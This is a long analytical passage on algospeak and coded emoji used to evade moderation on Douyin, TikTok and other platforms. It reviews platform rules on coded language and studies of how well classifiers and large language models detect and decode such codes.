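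Check51's most frequent explanation for the altered words was that they might break China's advertising law or had appeared in known penalty cases. The law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and the authorities have penalised many online merchants under it. But film narrators also alter "first", though a plot summary isn't advertising, and Cizhua advises that a phrase like "first day" is not a superlative. Creators have taken a real rule and applied it far outside its scope. Their belief is harder to correct than a pure invention, because Douyin can't tell them that the rule doesn't exist.

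Altered names for Xi Jinping and altered LGBTQ terms hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because they expect severe penalties. Film plots may also give them little reason to mention China's leader. But if Zhao is right, algospeak is most common where people expect a moderate penalty, and they may have no coded terms for the subjects they are most afraid to mention.

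### What advertising changed

Creators altered words less often in videos where they paused to read a sponsor's advertisement. Across 142,036 videos from 70 channels, the alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an advertisement, after adjusting for caption length and differences between channels. For the 189 terms that creators altered most often, it was 3.11 points lower. Zhao had expected creators to be more careful in sponsored videos, because a penalty on one could cost them more money.

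Zhao compared videos with advertisements to videos without them that the same channels posted on the same days. Creators altered 2.6% of drug words in videos with advertisements and 5.4% in those without. For police words, the shares were 1.3% and 3.3%. But creators altered "most", "first" and similar words more often in videos with advertisements, 3.0% of the time compared with 2.2%. Zhao interprets this as creators concentrating on the words that platforms explicitly warn about.

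That may be true, but the advertisement is part of the captions, so the extra altered superlatives could come from the sales pitch, where the law does apply. Zhao doesn't explain the drop in other alterations, but sponsors may dislike garbled captions. Only 498 videos had an advertisement, too few to support strong conclusions, and a channel's alteration rate didn't change significantly after its first advertisement.

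A Douyin channel's follower and like counts also had no significant relation to how much it altered its words. Altering words may still help creators find an audience, because the estimates from only 70 channels are very imprecise, and channels that had already lost viewers may have been the most eager to alter their words.

The 79.8% figure isn't an estimate for Chinese creators in general. Zhao chose film summaries because they are full of violence and sex, and because the films are usually unlicensed in China, which gives summarisers another reason to be nervous. Creators who repost their work on YouTube may also differ from those who don't.

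### Asking users why they do it

In *Le$bean or lesbian?*, Eddie Ungless, Nina Markl and Björn Ross surveyed marginalised TikTok users about why they altered words, and used a statistical model to test which motives were associated with doing so. Ungless, writing as mxeddie in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape*, reports that altering words depended mostly on what people posted about, and was common for subjects that users believed TikTok moderates. For some groups, particularly Black users, it was also a chance to be creative with language.

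The main result agrees with what creators told Steen, Yurechko and Klug in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The finding about creativity matters because someone who enjoys inventing spellings may keep doing so after the fear has gone.

The same three researchers examined the beliefs themselves in their study of censorship. They recruited people in Britain who had posted on TikTok, through a website that pays research participants. Of the 827 who completed the survey, 627 passed all three attention checks. About a quarter were gay, bisexual or asexual, partly because the researchers had recruited extra LGBTQ users. Only 45 respondents were Black and 45 were Asian, so any result for those groups is uncertain.

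The researchers asked about 13 kinds of content, including swearing, Covid, sex education and minority experiences. For each one, respondents said whether TikTok had removed or suppressed their posts, whether they thought its algorithm censored the subject, and whether they thought its published guidelines forbade it. Someone who thought the algorithm censored a subject but the guidelines didn't forbid it believed that TikTok had a hidden rule, or at least that its software didn't follow the published guidelines.

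Respondents also rated possible reasons why TikTok removed posts that seemed to follow its guidelines. These included stricter, unpublished guidelines for training the algorithm, mistakes by the algorithm, reports from users, and human moderators following their own opinions. Algospeak might get a video past an algorithm, but it would do little about a hostile viewer who reports everything a creator posts.

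Ungless and colleagues found that marginalised users often felt TikTok had censored posts that broke none of its guidelines. The survey can't show how often they were right. The researchers had told respondents that very few views might be a sign of suppression, so people could give the same answer whether TikTok had held back their video or it was just dull. The researchers also accept that the word "censorship" may have influenced respondents.

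### How a mistaken belief can last

Avoiding a word can be sensible even if the platform does not penalise it. Suppose a creator thinks there is a 10% chance that TikTok penalises the word "kill", and that the penalty would halve her audience. On average, she would then lose 5% of her views by using the word. If writing "unalive" loses her only 2%, because a few people find it confusing or silly, she should write "unalive".

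A creator who replaces a word with code can't find out whether the platform would have suppressed the original word. Her videos may do reasonably well because the code protects her or because there was nothing to protect her from. When a video does badly, she can blame another word and avoid that one too. Other creators see successful people writing "unalive" and copy them, and newcomers take the habit as evidence of a rule. Zhao similarly argues that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation, not on what the platform actually moderates.

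In this example, she should go back to "kill" only if she thinks the chance of a penalty is below 4%, since a 4% chance of a 50% loss equals the 2% she loses by using the code. If a public denial from TikTok lowered her estimate from 10% to 5%, she should still use the code. This may be part of the reason Douyin's denials have had so little effect. The other part is distrust, since a platform can change its software without telling anyone, and even a creator who believes today's denial can't be sure it will still be true next month.

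The same difficulty arises when a platform loosens a real rule, because a creator who never writes the plain word can't notice that the penalty has gone. The unofficial guides also have little reason to shorten their lists, since their readers will complain about a missing warning but will probably never discover an unnecessary one.

People also avoid words on one platform because of another platform's rules. Creators who post the same video everywhere tend to write for the strictest site, so Chinese speakers overseas who watch film summaries on YouTube read captions altered to suit Douyin's supposed rules. These creators would have no reason to change their captions even if YouTube announced that it allowed every word.

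By then a word may also have acquired uses unrelated to moderation. If a platform lifted its restrictions on words for death, the original reason for "unalive" would be gone, but some people would still hear a joke or a gentler tone in it. The pro-eating-disorder spellings on Instagram may have lasted partly because using them showed that a person belonged to the group.

None of this shows that the beliefs are false. People would develop the same vocabulary if the beliefs were true, and TikTok probably does penalize the use of some words.

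### Whether to go back to plain words

In 2025 and 2026 several writers urged people to stop using algospeak. The American magazine Reason (2025) found it disturbing that teenagers had reinvented the veiled speech of people under a dictatorship, and thought it worse that their self-censorship was "largely voluntary". Grierson argues that algospeak stigmatises the subjects it avoids and divides heavy users of social media from everyone else. She wants people to let it die out by using plain terms and encouraging their friends to do the same.

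Ungless doesn't object to wordplay in general, but he does when the subject is sexual violence. In the mxeddie post he criticises journalists and influencers for saying "grape" instead of "rape", because coded words make the subject harder to find or avoid and, he thinks, risk trivialising rape. He accepts that platforms may suppress the plain word, and that using it may hide videos meant to help. He would still rather have platforms discuss this with groups that work against sexual abuse than have everyone adopt coded words.

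The most forceful appeal is the blogger Anil Dash's October 2026 essay against "unalive". Dash (2026) thinks a generation has grown up letting platforms choose its words, without realising how extreme that is. He tells creators to decide what they mean before considering what a platform permits, build an audience on several sites, and agree with other creators to publish uncensored work. If a platform then limits their reach, he says, they should tell the press and use the controversy to attract support. He adds that they may find some of the limits never existed.

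Whenever he suggests this, creators tell him they will lose viewers, followers or advertising income. He replies, "Okay, what if they do?" They can move to places where nobody can stop them from speaking plainly, such as a podcast or an email newsletter.

That is a good answer for someone with a well-established blog but a poor one for a creator who pays her rent from TikTok. A newsletter reaches people who have already signed up, whereas TikTok's feed shows her videos to people who have never heard of her. The people with the most to say about the forbidden subjects also face the greatest risk, while Dash faces none. If a sex educator or a survivor of assault loses half of her audience, some of the people she might have helped will never see her videos.

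His suggestion that creators act together is much better than his appeal to courage. In the example above, a creator who tries the plain word alone gives up an extra 3% of her views on average and learns very little from a handful of videos. If the penalty doesn't exist, everyone who was avoiding the word could benefit from finding that out, but she alone would have taken the risk. A few hundred creators could share that risk by each posting a few videos and choosing at random which ones use the plain word and which the altered one. Their combined results would give people some reason to believe the answer. Broadcasters and charities could go first, since they don't depend on any one video for their income.

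## Emoji codes and platform rules on coded language, 2016 to 2026

The Unicode Consortium, an industry body, decides which emoji exist, so people can't respell an emoji or make up a new one, as they did with words to get "seggs" and "unalive". Instead, they nearly always give an existing emoji a new meaning. A platform can't simply block that emoji, because people also use it in its ordinary sense, so moderation depends heavily on what moderators must look for under its rules.

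### How a picture gets a second meaning

Some emoji codes are easy to guess because the picture looks like what it stands for. The peach resembles buttocks, and the maple leaf resembles a cannabis leaf. The corn emoji stands for "porn" because the words rhyme, so a reader who doesn't know the English word "corn" can't work it out from the picture. The skull stands for laughter by association, because people say they are dying of laughter.

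Other codes depend only on agreement between the people using them. *The Evolution of Emojis for Sharing Emotions* (2024) describes how an emoji's meaning can change completely depending on who receives it and their relationship to the sender. An outsider can't tell the meaning from the picture and has to infer it from how the two people use it.

The carrot emoji came to mean "vaccine" mostly by agreement. In September 2022 several Facebook groups, one with hundreds of thousands of members, were using it in place of the word, often in unverified stories about people whom vaccines had supposedly injured or killed. A carrot is long and pointed, like a syringe, but few people would make that connection without context. A sentence about somebody falling ill after a second carrot makes the meaning fairly clear. Facebook removed groups after journalists alerted it to them.

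The watermelon became a political symbol in the territories that Israel occupied in 1967, where the Israeli authorities restricted display of the Palestinian flag, because a slice has the flag's red, green, black and white. On social media, people later posted the watermelon emoji instead of the flag because they feared that Facebook and other platforms would suppress their posts. *Who Should Set the Standards* (2025) describes interviews with 19 Palestinian social media users, who were often confused about why platforms had removed their posts or suspended their accounts. Their experiences give some reason for the fear, but their confusion is not evidence that the flag caused the removals.

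The watermelon emoji's meaning is now so well known that it hides very little. People still use it to show support for Palestinians, much as Chinese users kept singing about the grass-mud horse after censors understood the joke. Researchers studying far-right comments on TikTok have also found the emoji used as a racist symbol for Black people, drawing on an old American stereotype. A moderator who sees a watermelon may therefore be looking at a political statement, a racist insult or a reference to the fruit.

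### Six years of emoji on Twitter

Robertson, Liza and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Journeys*, measured how the meanings of 348 emoji changed on Twitter between 2012 and 2018. They used word embeddings trained separately on each month's tweets. For each emoji, they found the closest words, measured how close those words were to the emoji in its first month and in a later month, and compared the two lists.

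Suppose the skull's similarity to "zombie" and "lmao" is (0.8, 0.1) in 2012 and (0.1, 0.8) in 2014. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) / (√0.65 × √0.65) ≈ 0.25.

An emoji whose neighbours had stayed the same would score 1, so this would be a large change. The real skull emoji changed in roughly this way. Its closest words in 2012 included "zombie" and "corpse", and by 2014 variants of "lmao" had replaced them.

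Most emoji changed much less than that. Robertson and colleagues sorted them by the pattern of their scores:

| Pattern | Emoji |
|---|---|
| Slow change, then fairly stable | 247 |
| Sudden, large and temporary change | 47 |
| Steady and accelerating change | 30 |
| Hardly any change until near the end | 15 |
| Small, temporary change | 9 |

The frog emoji was one of the 47. In 2012 and 2013 the words closest to it were about animals. In 2014 they came from a meme about Kermit the Frog, and from 2015 they included racist abuse and "pepe", the name of a cartoon frog popular with the far right. By 2017 the emoji was returning to the Kermit meme and becoming associated with gossip. A moderator who added it to a list of hateful symbols in 2016 would have had some reason to do so, but would soon have been flagging many posts that were just gossip.

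The words closest to the maple leaf emoji were about autumn from August to November and about cannabis for the rest of the year. People probably still write about cannabis during those months, but, as with "pot", the embedding mostly reflects the most common meaning, so a large number of tweets about falling leaves can hide other uses. If one watermelon emoji in a hundred stood for something hateful, the emoji's embedding would hardly change, so an emoji that looks stable in this study may still have coded uses.

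Robertson and colleagues also concluded, to their surprise, that emoji with concrete meanings change more than abstract ones. Their evidence is weak. They had concreteness ratings for only 16 of the emoji that changed most, and they compared the average rating, 4.59 out of 5, with the average of 3.04 for a large database of English words rather than with the average for emoji that didn't change. Most emoji are pictures of objects or people, so the stable ones would probably also have scored well above 3.04.

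### Classifiers that overlook the picture

Moderation software has often done badly with emoji even when their meaning was obvious. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, wrote 3,930 short test sentences about groups such as women, Muslims and disabled people. In some, an emoji replaced the name of the group or a threatening verb. In others, a small edit made a hateful sentence harmless or put the emoji back into words. The researchers tested Google's Perspective, along with a classifier of their own that they had retrained on emoji. These are the shares that each got right:

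| Test sentences | Perspective | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, group named in words | 98% | 97% |
| Hateful, emoji in place of the group's name | 14% | 83% |
| Hateful, emoji in place of a threatening verb | 94% | 84% |
| Harmless, friendly emoji in place of that verb | 20% | 75% |
| Hateful, emoji in place of both the group and the verb or insult | 0% | 79% |
| Harmless remark about a group, no emoji | 35% | 45% |
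| All 3,930 sentences | 69% | 88% |

Perspective scored 94% on threatening verbs, but it still classified four-fifths of the sentences as hateful when a friendly emoji replaced the weapon. Its scores apparently depended on the name of the group and not on the emoji, which also explains why it did so badly when the name was missing.

Fixing much of this took ten trained people three weeks. They wrote sentences meant to fool the current version of the classifier, and the researchers retrained it each week. This produced 5,912 examples, but the first 2,000 or so accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The retrained classifier was hardly any worse at recognising hate written only in words.

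The test covers a fairly easy kind of code, because its emoji mostly depict the group or action they replace. For example, an emoji of a person wearing a turban stands for Muslims. A classifier that does well on these sentences has learned to interpret familiar pictures, but could still miss an arbitrary code such as the carrot. It may also flag too many harmless remarks. Both classifiers flagged more than half of those in the table, which included a mention that a new manager was a woman.

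In *The Hidden Language of Harm*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label the emoji in 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019 and found that few were offensive in themselves. Most of the others strengthened an insult, softened it or had nothing to do with it, and the same emoji often appeared in all three roles. The researchers also sampled 1,000 random tweets for each common emoji, and classed an emoji as moderately associated with offence if 20 to 30% of its tweets were offensive. A filter that blocked an emoji with a rate of 25% would remove three inoffensive tweets for every offensive one.

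Zhou and colleagues may have underestimated how often an emoji alone makes a tweet offensive. They first used a classifier trained to detect offensive language to select tweets. If the classifier shared Perspective's weakness, it would have excluded many of the tweets in which only the emoji was offensive.

Language models can use more of the surrounding conversation, but they have also made many mistakes. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025) contains 1,000 test items, each with an ambiguous emoji and two contexts that give it different meanings. In one example, a woman sends a peach emoji after a conversation that involves either summer fruit or flirting. GPT-4, the best model tested, interpreted the emoji correctly 75.2% of the time and got both contexts right for 58.8% of the items. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 68.2% and 48.0%, and people scored above 88% on both measures.

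The gap between a model's two scores doesn't show that it fails to change its answer when the context changes, although Huang and colleagues interpret it that way. If GPT-4 was right 75.2% of the time and its mistakes in the two contexts were unrelated, it would get both right 0.752² ≈ 57% of the time, slightly less than it did. The results are still a warning that a model can have learned both meanings of an emoji and give the wrong one. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers also used it to mark the answers, including its own.

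### What the platforms forbid

In October 2020, TikTok promised to "stem the spread of coded language and symbols" that make hateful speech seem normal (TikTok, 2020). Its guidelines later prohibited "explicit or implicit content that attacks a protected group" (TikTok, 2024). The next version, which took effect on 13 September 2025, omits that phrase from its hate speech rule, as reproduced in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026). The change may make little difference in practice, because an implicit attack is still an attack, but moderators have less text to rely on when they want to remove a veiled insult.

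TikTok's 2025 guidelines treat symbols more strictly than hints. They ban "symbols and imagery associated with hateful movements", but "insinuations" that may demean a protected group can stay up, age-restricted and kept out of the For You feed. Anyone who posts something apparently neutral from a hateful organisation, such as a quotation, must make clear that they don't intend to promote it, whereas moderators have to find the context for an ordinary emoji themselves.

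YouTube's *Hate speech policy* prohibits hateful stereotypes in speech, text or imagery, but doesn't mention emoji or coded language. It says YouTube treats "implied calls for violence as real threats". According to ThePrint's *YouTube bans racial and sexual insults, but with exceptions*, the company's harassment rules also cover "veiled or implied threats". YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos, but the context that justifies the exception must appear in the video's images or audio, not just in its title or description.

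Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been more specific about veiled threats. Under its rule as worded in 2024, moderators could remove a coded threat only if the statement itself contained a sign of menace, such as a reference to past violence. They also needed a sign from outside the statement, such as a report from the person threatened or local knowledge that violence could follow. This protects people who make dark jokes, but it also means a moderator who recognises a code can't remove the threat without outside evidence.

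TikTok employees decide which terms count as coded. TikTok says they investigate new kinds of harmful content and add keywords "when needed", with help from specialists in hate speech and in particular countries. Hundreds of outside organisations can also report content through a special channel. YouTube's Intelligence Desk watches news, social media and user reports, and YouTube says it also consults outside experts to keep its policies ahead of coded language. Users can appeal the removal of a post, but they can't easily dispute an entry on a list that nobody outside the company has seen.

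TikTok publishes one test for when an innocent expression has become a code. It blocks hashtags that become "overwhelmingly associated" with content that breaks its rules. This standard is sensible because it would protect a watermelon hashtag that a few racists had adopted. But TikTok gives no numerical threshold for "overwhelmingly", and it applies the test to searches and hashtags rather than to emoji in comments.

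The public rules change slowly. TikTok's guidelines of May 2024 lasted about 16 months. toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to such documents, recorded that TikTok would replace the September 2025 version on 24 September 2026, a little over a year after it took effect. YouTube seems to update its rules more often. Its *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported more than 30 policy updates in 2018, though these covered all of the company's policies. These figures don't measure how often employees change the keyword lists, which matters more for a code that may last only a few days.

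### Under one video

*Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, a study by Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe published in November 2025 by the extremism research network VOX-Pol, illustrates what gets past these rules. It examines the comments under a single TikTok video, a Daily Mail clip of Elon Musk's speech at the time of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Musk made a raised-arm gesture during the speech, which started a long argument about what he meant. By 26 January the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments.

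The researchers collected comments by hand and found several kinds of far-right code. Some people wrote 88, a well-known neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Others posted a raised-hand emoji to show support for the gesture. Under most videos, that emoji would be a greeting or a request to speak, but here its meaning depended on the clip, so software that examined only the comment could not have interpreted it.

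But a moderator could have recognised much of what they found without knowing any codes. Some accounts had Hitler as their profile picture or a swastika in their username, and some commenters wrote Nazi slogans in full. TikTok's rules clearly prohibit these, so at least part of the failure was in enforcement. A moderator could also have learned the codes from the comments, where other users explained how to use them correctly.

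It is harder to say how large the failure was, because Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe don't report how many of the comments were coded or how many TikTok had already removed. A random sample of 400 comments would have been enough to estimate the coded share of the remaining comments to within about five percentage points. The study shows that such comments survived under a very prominent video, but not that they were common.

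Worldcrunch reports that the researchers Zibelnik and Ganslmeier took three days to find more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts using far-right dog whistles. In *Visual Dogwhistles in Social Media Narratives* (2026), Ganslmeier describes an archive of more than 50,000 videos and images that he collected over five years from far-right accounts and related communities. He studies typefaces, editing, audio and body language as well as emoji. Both collections started from a search for far-right material, so they can't show what share of TikTok it makes up, but they suggest that a list of forbidden emoji would cover only a small part of the coded vocabulary.

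In Spain, the code may be an ordinary word in capitals. Maldita.es' *Coded language and memes* (2025) opens with "CAFE", an old acronym for a slogan of the Falange, the Spanish fascist party. Most readers take it to mean coffee, so a platform can hardly ban the word.

### Terms or meanings

A company that writes a rule about coded language has to choose between naming the terms and describing the meanings. A list of terms is easy to apply, and moderators in different countries will apply it similarly. But someone has to keep the list up to date, as the frog shows, and it catches every innocent use of the words and pictures on it. A rule about meaning doesn't go out of date when people change their codes. But it works only if the moderator understands the code, so two moderators can follow the same rule correctly and reach different decisions.

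In March 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta's treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board objected that the word has several meanings and that many of the posts didn't praise violence. It recommended that Meta look for some further sign, such as a picture of a weapon, before removing such posts.

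The other case, from June 2022, concerned a Facebook video in which the Croatian town of Knin drives out its rats. The rats stood for the many ethnic Serbs who had fled Knin in 1995. Meta's rules already prohibited comparing an ethnic group to animals, but about 40 moderators left the video up. They may have missed the reference, or understood it but thought the rule applied only if the video named the Serbs. The Board decided that Meta should have removed the video. A list of banned terms would have caught it only if Meta had banned the ordinary word "rat".

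Banning coded language itself, whatever it means, would be the worst of the options, because it would punish a bereaved woman for writing "unalive" and a survivor of assault for saying "mascara". Firoozfar and colleagues, who developed a taxonomy of disguised expressions, caution that a disguise isn't evidence of harmful intent, since vulnerable people also use codes to protect themselves. They recommend using tools like their taxonomy to support a judgement about context, with human review where appropriate.

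In practice, companies combine the two approaches. TikTok's public rules describe meanings, and its employees keep keyword lists that they can change without rewriting the rules. A large platform would be hard to run any other way, but the published rules have less influence than they appear to. Software detects nearly all the videos TikTok removes, so the keyword lists and the classifiers' training usually determine what the rules mean.

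Platforms have a good reason to keep their lists of moderated terms secret: people who want to evade the lists would be the first to read them. But secrecy also encourages unofficial guides to risky words. Platforms could reduce this problem by publishing terms after they stop enforcing them. Retired terms would be of little use to someone trying to evade the current list, and everyone else would learn that they can use those words again.

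## Large language models as readers of coded language, 2023 to 2026

Most of the moderation software described so far needed people to supply either a list of terms or thousands of labelled posts. A large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text and can follow written instructions, can work without either. Engineers give the model a post and a moderation policy written in ordinary language, and ask whether the post breaks the policy.

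Suppose a school's online forum forbids selling exam answers. The night before a chemistry exam, a pupil writes, "I've got tomorrow's soup, £20 a bowl, don't tell Mr Harris." A keyword filter for "answers" misses this, and a classifier trained on last year's posts probably had no examples of "soup" used this way. A language model can use the date, the price and the request for secrecy to infer that the pupil is selling answers, even if nobody has used this code before. It could be wrong, since the pupil may be joking about the canteen.

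*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a shift from word lists and trained classifiers to models that follow instructions and a set of harm categories. It also cites research in which supplying a policy helped models detect hate speech and made them refuse fewer requests, although the reasons they gave varied in puzzling ways from model to model. The biggest practical difference is that a platform can cover a new kind of harm by rewriting a paragraph of instructions instead of labelling thousands of posts.

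*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of chatbot failures in real use, gives some idea of how much a written policy helps. Given a policy, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 61 of 68 unsafe cases and wrongly flagged five other cases, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 60 and wrongly flagged three. OpenAI's ready-made moderation service caught eight, and Microsoft's caught 33. The comparison favors the models with a policy, because the policy covered problems such as damage to a company's brand, which general moderation services don't usually check for. The collection also wasn't designed to test coded language.

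Early results on coded language were mixed. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, found that GPT-3's ability to identify dog whistles varied widely with the type of dog whistle and the group it targeted. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, tested GPT-4 on about 70 algospeak terms from earlier research. GPT-4 identified the intended word or idea for 79.4% of the terms when given the term alone, and for 98.5% when also given an example sentence.

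The test behind the second figure was easy in two ways, so the high score doesn't show that the problem is almost solved. Researchers had already published the terms, so GPT-4 may have learned their meanings in training. Every term was also a code, so the test couldn't measure how often GPT-4 would find a hidden meaning in an innocent word.

### Two thousand posts from TikTok and Bluesky

A moderator has to find the coded posts among many that contain no code. Firoozfar and colleagues tested this with 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts collected between October 2025 and May 2026. They chose some posts at random and others for containing likely codes. Two people read every post and marked any expression with a hidden meaning. They found at least one in 44.8% of the posts, so a program that always answered "no code" would have been right 55% of the time.

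The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4. Every model received the same basic instructions and four examples. In some runs, the instructions also included a taxonomy of the ways people disguise meaning, either the researchers' own, which has 11 classes, or one of four earlier ones.

The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for coded posts and the F1 for uncoded ones. Without a taxonomy, 87.9% of the posts that GPT-5.4 flagged were coded (its precision), and it flagged 60.3% of the coded posts (its recall). Its F1 on coded posts was therefore

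2 × 0.879 × 0.603 / (0.879 + 0.603) ≈ 0.715.

The same calculation for uncoded posts gives 0.827. GPT-5.4's macro-F1, the average of the two scores, was 0.771. Averaging stops a program from scoring well by ignoring one kind of post.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, no taxonomy | 0.771 | 0.816 | 0.790 |
| Macro-F1, 11 classes | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| Coded posts found, no taxonomy | 60% | 72% | 67% |
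| Coded posts found, 11 classes | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| Uncoded posts flagged, no taxonomy | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Uncoded posts flagged, 11 classes | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Exact expressions found, no taxonomy | 48% | 62% | 53% |
| Exact expressions found, 11 classes | 62% | 66% | 59% |

Two trained classifiers scored about 0.67 and 0.68, and a method based on word2vec scored only 0.51. All three language models did much better than these older programs, even without a taxonomy. The classifiers never trained on posts collected with the same keyword as the test posts. This imitates well what happens when a new code appears, although a platform's classifier would normally have seen many of the codes in use.

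The taxonomy's benefit varied by model. With it, GPT-5.4 made about 150 more correct flags and 35 more wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 made about 75 more correct flags and 55 more wrong ones, which means much of its change came from flagging posts more readily.

That readiness to flag posts would be a problem on a real platform, where coded posts are probably much rarer than in this sample. If one post in 100 were coded, Sonnet 4.6 with the taxonomy would flag about 80 coded posts and 1,430 uncoded ones in every 10,000. The real number of false positives would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately included posts with suspicious words. But many of the coded posts wouldn't break any rules either. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest the taxonomy may be useful for initial screening.

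Some earlier taxonomies lowered the models' scores. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.753 when its instructions included the categories that Calhoun and Fawcett had drawn from TikTok. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest that a taxonomy helps only if it covers enough kinds of disguise. A model given an incomplete list may overlook disguises that are not on it. A moderation policy that illustrates a general rule with a few examples could have the same effect.

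### Finding a code and understanding it

The 2,000 posts contained 1,737 coded expressions, or almost two for each coded post. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found fewer than half of these expressions, even though the researchers counted partial matches. It often correctly classified a post as coded but missed one of the codes or picked out the wrong words.

This may not matter if the model only has to decide which posts a person should read, but it matters more if the model has to work out what a post says. In a threat, for example, one code might stand for the victim and another for the act, and a model that finds only one could misunderstand the message. With the 11 classes, GPT-5.4 found about 240 more of the expressions but also produced about 230 more false positives.

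The models also had to define each code, but the scores measure only whether they detected a code and where they located it. A model that found "accountant" but defined it as a money launderer would have received full credit.

With the 11 classes, GPT-5.4 still found only 57% of the expressions that gave an ordinary word or sign a new meaning, compared with 90% of those that used altered spelling.

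The models also did much worse on 800 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of restaurants and other places, which Wan, Li and Huang (2026) had separately collected and labelled for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged only 17% of the coded reviews and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 54%. With the taxonomy's 11 classes, the figures rose to 42% and 79%. Firoozfar and colleagues hadn't adapted the classes to Chinese, so this is good evidence that the taxonomy is useful beyond the posts they built it for.

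One score is not a reliable measure of how well a model understands codes in general. Wan and colleagues tested several older models and found that none was best on every measure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but had more false positives, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had the best balance. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so these results probably understate what a platform could achieve in December 2026.

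### Codes with no community behind them

People were already using most of the codes in the TikTok and Bluesky posts, and the models may have seen explanations of them in training. Fillies and colleagues instead created their own altered sentences to measure how detection and understanding change with heavier disguise.

They began with 20 short false statements about Covid-19. GPT-4o identified the six words in each statement that had most influenced its judgement that the statement was false. A researcher then altered one, two, three, four or five of these words with each of the seven strategies in Fillies and Paschke's taxonomy, which produced 700 altered sentences.

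Seven models judged whether each sentence contained misinformation (detection) and tried to reconstruct its original words (recovery). For each model and strategy, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results of each task. Their theory predicts these S-shaped curves, each of which has a threshold at which the model succeeds half the time.

The researchers call one such threshold Majority Understandable Modulation. Altering a message beyond it makes the message harder to detect, but most of the audience can no longer understand it. They define a single reader's threshold as the point where the reader fails to understand most of the altered material, and a group's as the point where most of its members have reached their own.

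Confusingly, the paper also uses the name for the point at which most models stop detecting misinformation. The two points need to be separate, because the disguise is useless to the speaker if the audience stops understanding the message while models can still detect it.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers use as their main example, misclassified half of the sentences once they contained about 2.7 code words. But when a sentence contained just one unknown code word, the model recovered the original only 40% of the time. An audience that knew no more than GPT-4o-mini would therefore have lost the meaning of the code words well before the software stopped flagging the sentences.

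The detection curve shows how a model can flag a sentence that it only partly understands. Using the researchers' estimate of its steepness, 1.48, the share of sentences that GPT-4o-mini should still detect with one code word is

1 / (1 + e^(1.48 × (1 − 2.7))) ≈ 0.93.

It detected roughly nine in ten of these sentences but recovered only four in ten of the code words. The other words in the sentence were usually enough to reveal the subject.

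The figure of 2.7 is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 3.7 for what seems to be the same threshold. The lower number fits the rest of the evidence better, because the researchers report that four code words got about 80% of the sentences past the model, and a threshold of 3.7 with the same steepness would imply about 61%.

Altered spelling had much less effect. When the researchers replaced letters with numbers or similar symbols, or spelled words phonetically, most models still detected most of the misinformation. GPT-4o-mini could also reconstruct most of these words, no matter how many the researchers altered.

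### What the altered sentences can't show

All 20 original statements were false, so a model that called everything misinformation would have had a perfect detection score. The researchers suspect that models sometimes flag unusual text without recovering its meaning. To find out how often this happens, they would need to alter some true statements in the same way and count how many the models flagged.

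The lack of true statements also makes it hard to compare models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its detection threshold at 1.7 code words, earlier than GPT-4o-mini. It may have been worse at decoding the words, or less willing to label a puzzling sentence false. After several substitutions, a sentence may not make any clear claim, in which case "no misinformation" is a reasonable answer.

The 40% recovery rate comes from only 20 sentences, of which the model recovered about eight, so the true rate could easily be 25% or 60%. The scoring was also strict, since a reconstruction had to be at least 95% similar to the original. A model that wrote "physician" instead of "doctor" would probably have received no credit.

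More importantly, language models stood in for human readers, and no community used the codes, so no followers had learned them from earlier posts and no song or newspaper had explained them. The results therefore best reflect what happens when a stranger sees a code for the first time. A creator's regular audience would probably understand much more, as the researchers' theory predicts. They didn't test that prediction, which would require giving some readers previous experience with the code and others none.

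### Emerging terms and children's slang

Some terms are in use but too new for many people to have explained them in public. Sasse and colleagues tried to find such terms with a system that represents whole posts as lists of numbers, unlike the older searches based on seed words. It finds the posts most similar to those containing known dog whistles, and one version then asks a language model to list any dog whistles in the retrieved posts.

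In a collection of Reddit posts, the best model found 56% of the dog whistles that the researchers had held back, and about a fifth of its suggestions were right. On Twitter, another model found 60%, but a moderator would have had to reject about 105 of its suggestions for every real dog whistle.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The researchers checked the Twitter suggestions against a glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues had compiled, so a real dog whistle missing from the glossary counted as a mistake. They also chose small models that anyone could run, and a larger one would probably reject more of the bad suggestions. On the other hand, GPT-4 had picked out the dog whistles in the Reddit posts, so the better result partly measures agreement with another language model. None of the systems found the dog whistles that used emoji.

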